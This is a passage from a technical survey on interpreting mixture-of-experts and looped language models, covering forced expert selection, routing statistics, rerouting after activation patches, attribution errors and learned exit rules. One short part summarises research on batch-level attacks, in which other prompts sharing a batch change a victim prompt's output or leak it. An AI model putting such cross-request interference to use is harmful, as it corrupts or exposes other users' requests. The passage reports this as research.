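Adding a large bias to an expert's router score both selects the expert and gives it an unusually high weight. The top-scoring expert in Qwen3 normally has a weight of about 0.42, and adding 8 to the target expert's score raises its weight to about 0.96. Athmaram and colleagues separated the effect of selection from the effect of weight by setting the weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times the normal level, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight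 experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability above its normal level at any weight tested.

The religion path raised the probability of religion words 3.7 times as much as a control using other experts that the router selects equally often. So neither selection frequency nor weight alone explains the effect. The choice of expert determines the direction of the effect, and the expert's weight determines its size.

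Models also differ in whether they rescale the weights of selected experts to sum to 1. OLMoE does not. Its selected experts' weights naturally total about 0.4, and the same bias raises the total to about 0.98, making the whole layer's output much stronger. With this increase, the clock-time path had no effect on OLMoE's output. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its natural level, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%. Comparisons of forced selection between models need to control for this change in total weight.

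Building a path from the experts that a concept's words select most often did not reliably produce a path that promotes the concept. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one. The nature path even made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. Comparing models gives a similar picture:

| Model | Share of a concept's words that agree on the top expert | Probability of religion words, relative to a random path |
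|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.83 | 0.2 |

The effect was largest in the model that routed a concept's words to the same expert least consistently. Four models are too few for a general rule, and they differ in many other ways, including how they treat weights. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an expert promotes a concept just because the concept's words are usually routed to it.

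A possible explanation is that experts have several unrelated roles. *RouterInterp* presents evidence that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow features rather than one broad domain. Descriptions based on this idea predicted the routing of GPT-OSS-20B with 77% higher accuracy than earlier methods. If an expert handles both plant names and quotation marks, for example, its frequent use on nature text reflects only part of what it does.

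Forced selection also doesn't show whether the model relies on these experts in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues compared removing one naturally selected religion expert at one layer with removing another expert whose output had a similar size. The difference in the probability of religion words was −0.09 percentage points, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.24. The model may compensate for one missing expert, so removing a whole path would be a better test.

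### An audit of routing statistics

Researchers often describe experts by when the router selects them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), for example, describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active across domains and links it to reasoning structure and syntax. Pruning methods use routing statistics to decide which experts a model can do without, then delete those experts to shrink the model.

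Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed. They used four statistics, each calculated over a body of text:

- how often the router selects the expert
- the average size of the expert's output
- the expert's average weight when selected
- how much the expert's output varies.

The test of each statistic covered five layers in each of three models: OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions per layer, it ranked the active experts by that statistic. It then measured how much worse the model predicted the next token when the highest-ranked expert was removed, and did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic measures importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more damage.

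It did not do so reliably in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The largest effect was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and the direction often changed from one layer to the next.

To check that their audit could detect a real effect, Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by their weight at the token in question instead of an average over many tokens. This gave an effect of 0.231 at the last layer of OLMoE, which they treat as a real signal. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they required two statistical tests to agree and the second gave p = 0.019, above their corrected threshold of 0.01. They dismissed a similar effect of 0.222, for output variation at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, because it failed the second test. The audit therefore rules out strong relationships between these statistics and importance, but it could easily have missed weak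 ones.

A further experiment by Engmann and colleagues helps explain why pruning can work anyway. They removed up to seven of the eight active experts at a single layer of OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest weight, and repeated this at six layers. Removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 at each of the first five layers tested and by 0.431 at the last. If almost any expert in an early layer can be removed with little effect, almost any rule for choosing which to remove will appear to work.

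The audit compares only experts that are active at the same token, so it tests how much an expert matters when it runs. An expert's total importance over a body of text also depends on how often it runs. Deleting an expert that the router almost never selects is likely to be harmless for that reason alone, which is consistent with the audit.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built a small language model with 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers, and identified experts' roles from the words their outputs promote. Blocking one expert associated with time reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking one associated with places reduced that of place words by 23%. Blocking experts associated with numbers or with connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected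 them for the test prompts. Rare selection can limit how much an expert matters, but it does not show what the expert does when it runs.

### Did the router select the best experts?

Inferring an expert's role from when it is selected also assumes that the router sends tokens to the experts that help most. Yoon and colleagues tested this assumption on a model's own solutions to mathematics problems, which they had verified as correct. At one layer and one token, they replaced the router's selection with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probabilities the model gave the actual next token.

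The choice of experts hardly mattered for most tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer, 79% of tokens had an average probability above 90% under the alternative sets, and the best set improved on the router's by only 0.2 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues call a token fragile if its average probability was 50% or less, which was true of 7% of tokens. The router's selection was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, whereas a random pick would be best for about 3%. For these tokens, the best set gave the next token an average probability of 60.6%, compared with 40.2% for the router's selection.

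The 20-point gap overstates the router's failure because it compares one selection with the best of many, chosen with the answer already known. The rankings are more informative. The router's selection was among the ten best sets for 37% of fragile tokens, about as often as a random draw from its own top candidates would be (30%).

Yoon and colleagues trace this to training. Write C for the model's loss on the next token. If the selection does not change, the effect of a small change in expert j's score on the loss is

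∂C/∂s(j) = g(j) · ∇C · (E(j, x) − h) if the router selected j, and 0 otherwise,

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. For a selected expert, training raises the score if moving h towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. For any other expert the gradient is zero, and the model never computes the expert's output. In the four-expert example, expert 3 would return 20, but even if 20 were exactly what the next layer needed, this part of training could not discover it. Models usually also have a mechanism that spreads tokens more evenly among experts, but it depends on how busy the experts are and not on which would have predicted the next token better. Selection frequency therefore partly reflects habits that the router formed early in training.

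To test whether a better router could make better use of the existing experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer sets of experts that had given a lower loss. This slightly improved results on competition mathematics problems for both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. On the original solutions, the new router selected the best set for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the correct next token for these tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%.

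## How one expert edit changes the experts chosen later

When an experimenter replaces an expert's output, the change enters the residual stream, which every later router takes as input. Some of these routers may then select different experts, whose outputs change the stream again. One edit can therefore affect the answer through experts that the experimenter did not change.

### How a small shift swaps an expert

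Suppose a later layer runs the two highest-scoring experts for each token. Experts 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 1 and 0.9, and would return 10, 0 and 20. The layer runs experts 1 and 2, and the weighted sum of their outputs is 7.3. An edit in an earlier layer then gradually raises expert 3's score to 1.1 and changes nothing else in the later layer. While the score is below 1, the output stays at 7.3 because expert 3 does not run. When the score passes 1, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps to 12.7. The output then rises only slightly, to 12.9, as the score reaches 1.1.

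The two experts have equal scores at the moment of the swap, so the new expert gets the weight of the one it replaces:

jump = weight at the tie × (new expert's output − old expert's output) = 0.27 × (20 − 0) = 5.4.

The size of the jump does not depend on the size of the change that causes it. A change from 0.999 to 1.001 would produce almost the same jump.

Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, divide a layer's possible inputs into regions, one for each set of experts the router can select. The layer's output changes smoothly within a region but can jump at a boundary, where a selected and an unselected expert have equal router scores. They prove that a randomly drifting input will eventually reach a boundary, and that only two experts will be tied when it does. In a small image model, they moved an input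 across a boundary by smaller and smaller amounts, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They chose an input with a large jump, so the test does not show how large jumps usually are.

Many of the jumps in a layer's output when its selected experts change are probably small. In a layer that runs eight experts, a swap at the selection threshold replaces the one with the lowest weight, and its replacement may return a similar vector. Engmann and colleagues found that even removing most of a layer's active experts often changed OLMoE's predictions very little.

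Expert swaps are very common. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. Both used the same weights and differed only in numerical details such as rounding. About 10% of router decisions still differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. An activation patch usually disturbs the model much more than rounding does, so an experimenter who recomputes expert choices should expect some to change after almost any patch.

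An edit to one expert may change later expert choices more easily in models with more experts. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models with the same total size but different numbers of experts. Near-ties, where the gap at the threshold was less than 1% of the spread of the token's scores, rose from 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64.

The swaps also affect the output. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical differences in a model's logits had a standard deviation of 0.240 at token positions where every layer selected the same experts, and 0.457 where at least seven layers disagreed. This is only a correlation, since a larger numerical error could cause both the swaps and the change in logits. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence by making the training system reuse the experts that the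 generating system had selected, while leaving the weights free to change. This halved the divergence between the two systems' predictions, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a dense Qwen3 model.

### Why gradients miss the jump

When there are too many possible edits to run them all, researchers often estimate their effects from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a value changes slightly. In the example above, the gradient for expert 3's score is zero at the start, so the estimated effect of raising the score is also zero.

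A more careful method applies the edit gradually, measures the gradient at several points and adds up the predicted changes. In the example, five evenly spaced measurements give a predicted total change of 0.16. As the number of measurements grows, the prediction approaches 0.20, but the true change is 5.6.

Xu and colleagues prove why this happens. Let f(t) be the output when a fraction t of the edit has taken effect. Then

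f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + Σ (f just after a switch − f just before it),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the sum covers every switch of experts along the way. More gradient measurements give a better estimate of the integral, but they do not include the sum. Letting the routers select experts again at each point does not solve this. The measurements on either side of a switch give the slope on each side, and neither gives the height of the step between them. Second derivatives have the same limitation, since they describe how the slope changes within a smooth stretch.

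### Running the same edit with later experts held

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using 158 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced a selected expert with a high-scoring unselected one, at up to three layers in the second half of the network. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the reference answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor.

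For 24 of these questions, they ran 32 combinations of expert replacements, half at two layers and half at three. They ran each combination twice, once with later routers choosing experts again and once with those routers keeping their original experts but still able to change the weights. They then compared both results with a gradient estimate, which uses first and second derivatives at five points on the path from the original expert's output to the replacement's.

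| | Qwen3.6, recomputed | Qwen3.6, held | Gemma 4, recomputed | Gemma 4, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average error of the estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |

When the expert choices were held fixed, the estimate was almost exact. When they were recomputed, its error was about half the average effect on Qwen and 30% of it on Gemma. On a subset of eight combinations per question, using twenty points instead of five reduced the error by only about 1.5% on Gemma and less than 0.1% on Qwen.

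The average effect with held choices was 91.2% as large as with recomputed choices on Qwen, and 92.8% as large on Gemma. Rerouting can still account for more than a tenth of an individual edit's effect, because increases and decreases can cancel in the average. Suppose one edit has an effect of 0.15 with recomputed choices and 0.05 with held choices, and another has an effect of 0.05 with recomputed choices and 0.15 with held choices. Both averages are 0.10, even though rerouting changed each effect by 0.10.

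In the experiment, the rerouting effect of a single combination, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.0583 on Qwen and 0.1233 on Gemma, or 54% and 31% of the average effect with recomputed choices. Rerouting must have strengthened some effects and weakened or reversed others, so much of its influence cancelled out in the averages. The average rerouting effects are also close to the errors of the gradient estimate, 0.0553 and 0.1215. The estimate appears to have predicted each edit's effect with choices held fixed and missed nearly all of the rerouting effect.

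At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma. On average, 3.2 layers changed on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma, out of at most ten where the router could select different experts. An edit near the start of the network would have more routers after it, so its effect on routing could well be larger.

### Predicting the later switches

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the rerouting effect without running the edit. It has five steps:

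1. Run the unedited prompt. Record the router scores and what each candidate expert returns, including experts that the router did not select.
2. Calculate derivatives that describe how a change in one layer's expert output would shift each later router's scores and the final answer.
3. Enter the edit and use the derivatives to predict the new scores at the next router.
4. Apply the model's real selection rule to those scores. If a new expert enters the top eight, use its recorded output to predict the scores at the routers after it, and continue to the last layer.
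5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the later experts held, and subtract the result.

In symbols, let z(s) be the recorded scores at layer s, d(s) the predicted change in them, and g the rule that turns scores into expert weights, with zero for every unselected expert. L(s) is the derivative of g at the recorded scores. Then

r(s) = g(z(s) + d(s)) − g(z(s)) − L(s) · d(s)

d(t) = Σ H(t, s) · r(s), summing over all layers s before t.

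Here r(s) is the part of the weight change that a straight-line estimate misses, and H(t, s) converts it into a change in the scores at layer t. A similar sum, S, converts all the r(s) into a change in the answer. At the edited layers, g uses the experts that the experimenter assigned. The full prediction is

predicted effect = derivative estimate + S(recomputed) − S(held).

The derivative estimate uses first and second derivatives only at the original output. Everything after the first step is approximate, because the recorded expert outputs come from the unedited run and an expert's output would change once its input changed.

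Across all 158 questions, with 13 edits each, the predictor's error was 60% to 63% lower than the five-point estimate's on Qwen's three benchmarks, and 22% to 47% lower on Gemma's. Of the five combinations with the largest effects among 32, the predictor found an average of 3.96 on Qwen, compared with 3.17 for the five-point estimate. The gain on Gemma was smaller and about as large as its standard error. Adding up the measured effects of the individual replacements found only about 3.5 of the five on Qwen, so the effects of replacements at different layers do not simply add.

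The predictor is far too slow to be a useful shortcut, since it needs about 112 seconds for 32 edits to one Qwen prompt, while running the edits takes 2.3 seconds. Its advantage was also much smaller in earlier tests with 16-bit numbers, a common format for running these models, where it reduced the error by about 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma. It is mainly useful as evidence that later switches explain much of what the gradients miss.

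### Integrated Gradients and the attribution contract

The same problem affects Integrated Gradients, which divides an output score among the input tokens. The residual is the gap between the sum of these shares and the total change in the score, as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100% if the shares add up to far more than the total change.

Nguyen ran the OLMoE test on 60 questions with 20, 50 and 200 steps. When the routers selected experts again at every step, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the experts were held fixed, it fell smoothly from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot tests, although the contrast was less clear.

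The 17% is still much worse than the nearly exact estimates Xu and colleagues got when they held the expert choices fixed. They edited a few expert outputs late in the network, whereas Nguyen's path runs from a blank input to a full prompt and passes through every layer. Nguyen also used 16-bit numbers, which may have added some error.

Nguyen argues that an attribution has a clear meaning only if the researcher specifies five things, which together form an "attribution contract":

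- the score to explain, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive a share.

The results depend on which tokens are scored, as well as on whether the experts are held fixed. When OLMoE's own generated tokens could receive a share of the score, they got 29% of the total, and the question got 25%. Someone looking for the words in the question that mattered might wrongly conclude that the model had mostly ignored it. Keeping the generated tokens fixed and dividing the score among the prompt tokens alone changed about two of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

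For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model. Its residual fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256, and a version trained to follow instructions reached 13% with 2,048 steps, with small rises along the way. Nguyen replayed the model's original unmasking order at every step, so the test is more like the OLMoE test with held experts than the one with recomputed experts. The contrast may therefore come more from holding the choices fixed than from diffusion. The two models also differ in size, design and training data.

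A ranking of tokens can be useful even when the residual is large. Nguyen removed OLMoE's input tokens in order of their attributed importance and measured how the score changed. The ranking did better than random orders for 91% of output tokens. When Nguyen instead added tokens to an empty input, most important first, it did better for 78%. The ranking's performance was only weakly related to the size of the residual. A researcher can use such a ranking to choose which tokens to test, but cannot treat the shares as exact portions of the score.

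### Rerouting after a change to the weights

An experimenter can also edit a model's weights, for example to correct a fact it has learned. Gu, Wei and colleagues (*MoEEdit*, 2026) made 1,000 such edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared which experts were selected before and after. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. With eight experts per token, an overlap of 24% means that about three stayed the same, and 88% means that between seven and eight did. The table gives the averages for layers 11 to 40, in three groups of ten.

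| Editing method | Overlap on prompts about edited facts | Overlap on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 17–27% | 16–27% |
| Fine-tuning | 24–30% | 25–31% |
| UnKE | 44–52% | 42–50% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 47–54% | 49–53% |
| MoEEdit without its projection | 73–74% | 73–74% |
| MoEEdit | 87–90% | 87–90% |

Editing the experts changed routing about as much for unrelated prompts as for prompts about the edited facts. An edit to an expert's weights affects every prompt that uses the expert, whereas an activation patch affects only the run in which the experimenter applies it.

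MoEEdit reduces this drift by limiting how each expert's weights can change. It collects the expert's internal activations on a set of prompts for which the model's behaviour should stay the same, and finds directions in which these activations have almost no component. It then projects the weight change onto those directions. The edited expert returns almost the same output for these prompts, so later routers receive almost the same input.

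The projection adds about 15 percentage points of overlap. Even without it, MoEEdit's overlap was well above that of the other methods, so most of its advantage must come from other parts of the method. For example, it spreads its changes over five layers, while the other methods changed only one.

Stable routing also does not guarantee that an edit leaves other facts unchanged. UnKE and size-limited fine-tuning had similar overlaps, but UnKE scored 48 out of 100 on a test of whether unrelated facts survived, while size-limited fine-tuning scored 71. MoEEdit scored 81. Gu and colleagues did not run the edited models with the original experts held fixed, which would have shown how much of the damage came from rerouting.

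Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates a model's weights, which can change the experts its router selects. Researchers use "routing replay", which *PR2* (2026) describes, to make the updated model reuse the experts that an older version selected. This makes training more stable, but may prevent the model from training experts that its updated router would select.

### When prompts in a batch share experts

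To save time, software usually processes several prompts together in a batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that in a model without mixture-of-experts layers, the computations for one prompt in a batch cannot affect those for another. Some routing rules in mixture-of-experts models do allow one prompt to affect the computations for another.

One such rule limits how many tokens an expert can process at once. Suppose expert 1 has room for two tokens, and two prompts in a batch each have two tokens that the router scores highest for expert 1. If the layer assigns tokens in order, the first prompt's tokens fill expert 1 and the second prompt's tokens skip it. If a patch makes the router send the first prompt's tokens to expert 2 instead, the second prompt's tokens go to expert 1, which changes that prompt's output even though nobody edited it.

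In a toy experiment in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) used the other prompts in the batch to change Mixtral's most likely answer to "1+1=" from "2" to "1". Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they had to add one to produce this effect.

Newer routing rules can make a token's experts depend on other requests in the batch even without a capacity limit. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, speed up text generation by letting each token keep only its first few experts and fill its remaining slots with experts the batch is already using. With three experts kept, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 80.4% under normal routing and 51.2% with the same three experts and no borrowing. Much of the model's accuracy therefore depended on experts that a token got only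 because of other requests. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) adds a preference for experts that the batch used at the previous step, so a token's experts also depend on the history of other requests.

Even under normal routing, batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which experts the router selects. There is little evidence on how much this affects complete answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt in five different batches and got four different answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and two from a dense Qwen3 model. A repeat of the experiment produced two answers from the first model and one from the second.

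If prompts share experts, the usual expression M(b | A ← A(s)) is incomplete, because the output for b also depends on the other prompts in the batch. Writing R for those prompts and their order, the patched output becomes

M(b, R | A ← A(s)).

The unit of the counterfactual is now the whole batch. The patch affects the prompt that contains the site and may also affect the prompts in R. An experimenter who holds expert choices fixed has to say whether they are fixed for every prompt or only for the patched one. Putting the base and source prompts in the same batch, as researchers may do for speed, is also risky because a patch to the base run could then change later layers of the source run.

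The simplest solution is to remove any capacity limit and run one prompt at a time. Oncescu and colleagues point out that borrowing experts has no effect in a batch of one. But this setup differs from a deployed system whose requests share experts. To study the deployed system, the experimenter can keep the other requests in the batch the same with and without the patch, then repeat the comparison with other batches.

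Tokens in the same prompt can still compete for experts when prompts are run separately. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes a method that makes all the tokens in a sequence compete for a shared pool of expert places. A patch at a later token could then change which experts run at an earlier one. This cannot happen in an ordinary language model, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

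## Looped models and learned stopping

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every loop, but a patch can change the number of loops. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can change which weights the network uses.

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe the basic design with three functions:

h(0) = P(x)

h(t) = F(h(t−1)), for t = 1, 2, …, R

output = G(h(R))

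P turns the input text into a starting state, with one vector per token. F is the shared block of layers, which the network applies R times. G turns the last state into a prediction.

Two open language models of this kind, Ouro and Huginn, appear in much of the research. Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), applies its whole stack of layers up to four times. Huginn runs two layers once, repeats a block of four layers as often as the user chooses, and then runs two final layers. Unlike Ouro, it also feeds the original input back into the block at every loop.

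### A learned exit rule

Ouro has a small gate that reads the state after each loop and returns a number e(t) between 0 and 1. This is the probability of stopping after loop t, given that the model has not stopped earlier. With at most T loops, the probability that loop t is the last one is

q(t) = (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(t−1)) × e(t), for t < T

q(T) = (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(T−1))

The final loop gets all the remaining probability, so the q values add up to 1. The model adds up the q values loop by loop and stops at the first loop where the sum reaches a threshold. This rule is deterministic, so a patched run and its comparison run don't need to share random draws for the exit.

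The table gives an example for a model with at most four loops and a threshold of 0.6. It compares a base run with the same run after a patch at loop 2 raises e(2) from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Loop | e, base run | q, base run | Sum, base run | e, patched run | Sum, patched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.685 | never runs | – |

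The base run stops after loop 3 and the patched run after loop 2, so the patched run has no loop 3. The stopping point changes only if the patch raises e(2) to about 0.56. Below that value, the patch can change the gate's output without affecting when the model stops.

The running sum also depends on loops before the patch. Suppose the source run has e(1) = 0.5 and e(2) = 0.3, so its sum reaches 0.65 after loop 2 and it stops. Copying its entire state after loop 2 into the base run gives the base run the same e(2), but the base run keeps its own e(1) of 0.1. Its sum is therefore only 0.37, and it continues. To make the patched run stop when the source run did, an experimenter has to copy the sum as well as the state.

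The same patch has different effects under other exit rules. An older rule, which *LT2* (2026) describes, adds up the gate's outputs and stops when the total reaches 0.99. In the example, the total after three loops is 0.9, so the base run would continue to loop 4. One rule for Huginn stops when the predictions hardly change from one loop to the next. Under that rule, a patch could probably delay the exit by disturbing the state, whatever information the patch carried.

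### Recomputed and held stopping

Suppose we measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and we could read off this difference after every loop.

| | After loop 2 | After loop 3 | After loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Patched at loop 2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

The base run stops after loop 3 and returns −4. With recomputed stopping, the patched run stops after loop 2 and returns +1, an effect of 5. With held stopping, the experimenter forces the patched run to continue through loop 3, and the effect is 3. The rerouting effect is the difference, 2. If the source run took all four loops, copied stopping gives an effect of only 1. The patch's influence fades with more loops, so the measured effect depends on when the model stops.

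For a single next-token prediction, exits are easier to study than expert choices. The exit determines which state the model reads its answer from but does not change the states. If the experimenter runs every loop and records the prediction and the gate's output after each one, a single patched run gives the results for all three definitions.

A forced exit means reading the prediction after a fixed loop, regardless of what the exit rule would have done. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) uses forced exits to separate the trajectory (the sequence of hidden states) from the rule that picks one of those states. The paper does not patch activations, but its results show why the separation matters.

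Popescu and colleagues trained small models on MANO, a set of arithmetic problems modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and allowed up to six loops. Some models learned an exit gate during training. Others learned to make predictions at every loop, with a fixed weight on each loop, and were given a simple stopping rule after training. One such rule stops when the gap between the two highest logits is large enough. In the best setting, models with this rule needed an average of 1.38 loops to reach 95% accuracy. Models with learned gates needed 2.80 or 3.58, depending on the type of gate.

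One model with a learned gate reached only 76.1% accuracy even when it ran all six loops, whereas a model with fixed weights reached 100%. Popescu and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the states of a fixed-weight model but did not help a model that had learned its gate during training, so the gates themselves were not the main problem. Learning a gate probably changes the states as well as the exit, because the gate's exit probabilities also determine how much each loop's prediction counts in training.

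In Ouro, where the states were already fixed, simple stopping rules did about as well as the learned gate. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule had higher accuracy in five of twelve comparisons, by at most 0.3 percentage points, and used fewer loops in seven. If a patch has a large effect under Ouro's gate but a small one under a rule that performs just as well, much of the effect comes from when the model exits.

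No study appears to have measured how often a patch changes the exit step. The patching experiments described below either used a fixed number of loops or did not report exits. Measuring this in Ouro would take little compute. Le and colleagues point out that the threshold in its released code determines only which loop's logits the model returns, and the remaining loops run anyway. An experimenter could patch a few thousand prompts, record the gate's outputs, and count the changed exits at several thresholds.

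### Tokens that stop early

When a model processes a whole text, one token's exit can affect later tokens. In most looped transformers, tokens attend to earlier tokens separately at each loop. At loop 3, token 6 uses the keys and values that token 5 produced at loop 3. (A token's key helps determine how much attention it gets, and its value is what the other tokens receive from it.) Software stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them. If token 5 stopped after loop 2, it has no stored keys or values for loop 3.

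Suppose token 6 divides its attention equally between token 5 and itself, and its own value is 2. Token 5 stopped after loop 2 with a value of 4, which would have become 10 at loop 3. What token 6 receives at loop 3 depends on what the software uses in place of token 5's missing value.

| Treatment of the missing entry | What token 6 receives at loop 3 |
|---|---|
| Run token 5's remaining loops anyway | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
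| Reuse token 5's entry from loop 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
| Leave token 5 out | 2 |

Ouro uses the first method, but *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) points out that this removes most of the benefit of stopping early. Huginn can reuse the latest available entry, and Mixture-of-Recursions can leave the token out. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), each loop overwrites the previous loop's entry, so later tokens always use the most recent version. Ordinary transformers with early exit have the same problem, and *River-LLM* (2026) lists two more remedies for them: computing the missing entries when a later token needs them, and restricting where tokens may exit. *CHASE* (2026) instead trains a looped model with the gaps so that it learns to work with them.

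A patch to token 5 can therefore affect token 6 just by changing when token 5 stops. If the patch shortens token 5's run from three loops to two, token 6 receives 3 or 2 instead of 6, even if token 5's keys and values at the first two loops are unchanged. Held stopping has to fix the exit of every token, including the unpatched ones.

The shortcut of running every loop and choosing the exit afterwards also fails here, because it fills in entries that would be missing in a real run. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes such a difference in its own evaluations. When the model processes a known text in one pass, later tokens can use entries from loops that earlier tokens had officially skipped. Those entries never exist when the model generates text one token at a time. An experimenter who patches a complete prompt in one pass may therefore be studying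 a network without the gaps that occur when people use the model.

### What counts as a site when weights repeat

Looped models run the same layer several times, so Wang and Reid (2026) number each run as a separate site in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B, with 48 layers and four loops, has 192 sites. Huginn with 16 loops has 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) unrolls it in the same way. A standard activation recorder keeps only the value from the last loop and gives no warning.

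The experimenter can patch one use of a layer, patch all its uses, or change the shared weights. Suppose the block doubles a number, starting from 1, for three loops.

| Intervention | States after loops 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 8 | 8 |
| Set the state to 3 after loop 1 | 3, 6, 12 | 12 |
| Set the state to 3 after every loop | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Change the weights so that the block triples | 3, 9, 27 | 27 |

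When every loop is patched at a site that covers the whole state, each patch erases the effect of the one before, so only the last matters. At a smaller site, such as one attention head's output, the patches in different loops can add up. Changing the weights replaces the operation in every loop, for every token and prompt. The result shows what a different model would do and may not reveal what any particular activation carried.

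### Does each loop do the same thing?

Patching a layer in all its loops is easiest to interpret if the layer performs the same function each time. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, recorded the states of four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems, for up to 128 loops. In three of the models, including Huginn, each layer's state settled at its own fixed point, so the block repeated the same cycle of states at every loop. In the fourth, Ouro, the states kept drifting. But in all four models, each layer's attention patterns over the first eight loops were most similar to that layer's patterns in other loops.

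Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop often goes through the same stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once. Early layers in the loop tend to spread information between tokens, and later ones refine the next-token prediction. This suggests that it is reasonable to compare the same layer across loops. But they compared loops using recorded activations, not patches, so their results don't show that a layer would respond to a patch in the same way each time.

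Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that one block can carry out different operations depending on the state that enters it. They trained small models to follow eight links in a graph. The models' intermediate predictions sometimes advanced one node per loop and sometimes two. Wu and colleagues then froze a model that had learned the task in six loops, and trained linear maps to adjust the state before a seventh loop. With one map, the seventh loop advanced one node in 99.6% of tests, compared with 48.2% without the map. With another, it advanced two nodes in 98.2%.

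To find out how the state selects the operation, they patched attention. An attention head's output depends on its pattern, which determines where it reads, and on the values it reads there. Suppose the source run is at node C, which links to D in its graph. The base run is at node A, which links to B, and in the base run's graph C links to E. Copying the source run's pattern should make the base run look up C in its own graph and output E. Copying the head's whole output should produce D. In the small models this happened in 77.8% and 80.9% of cases.

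They repeated the experiment in Ouro-2.6B, after lightly training it on stories in which people pass a letter along a chain, and got 71.1% and 93.8%. They again trained a map that steered the model towards the right answer. Ouro answered 251 of 256 long questions correctly with steering and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads at loop 4 from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying patterns from a different loop gave none, even though the heads had the same weights.

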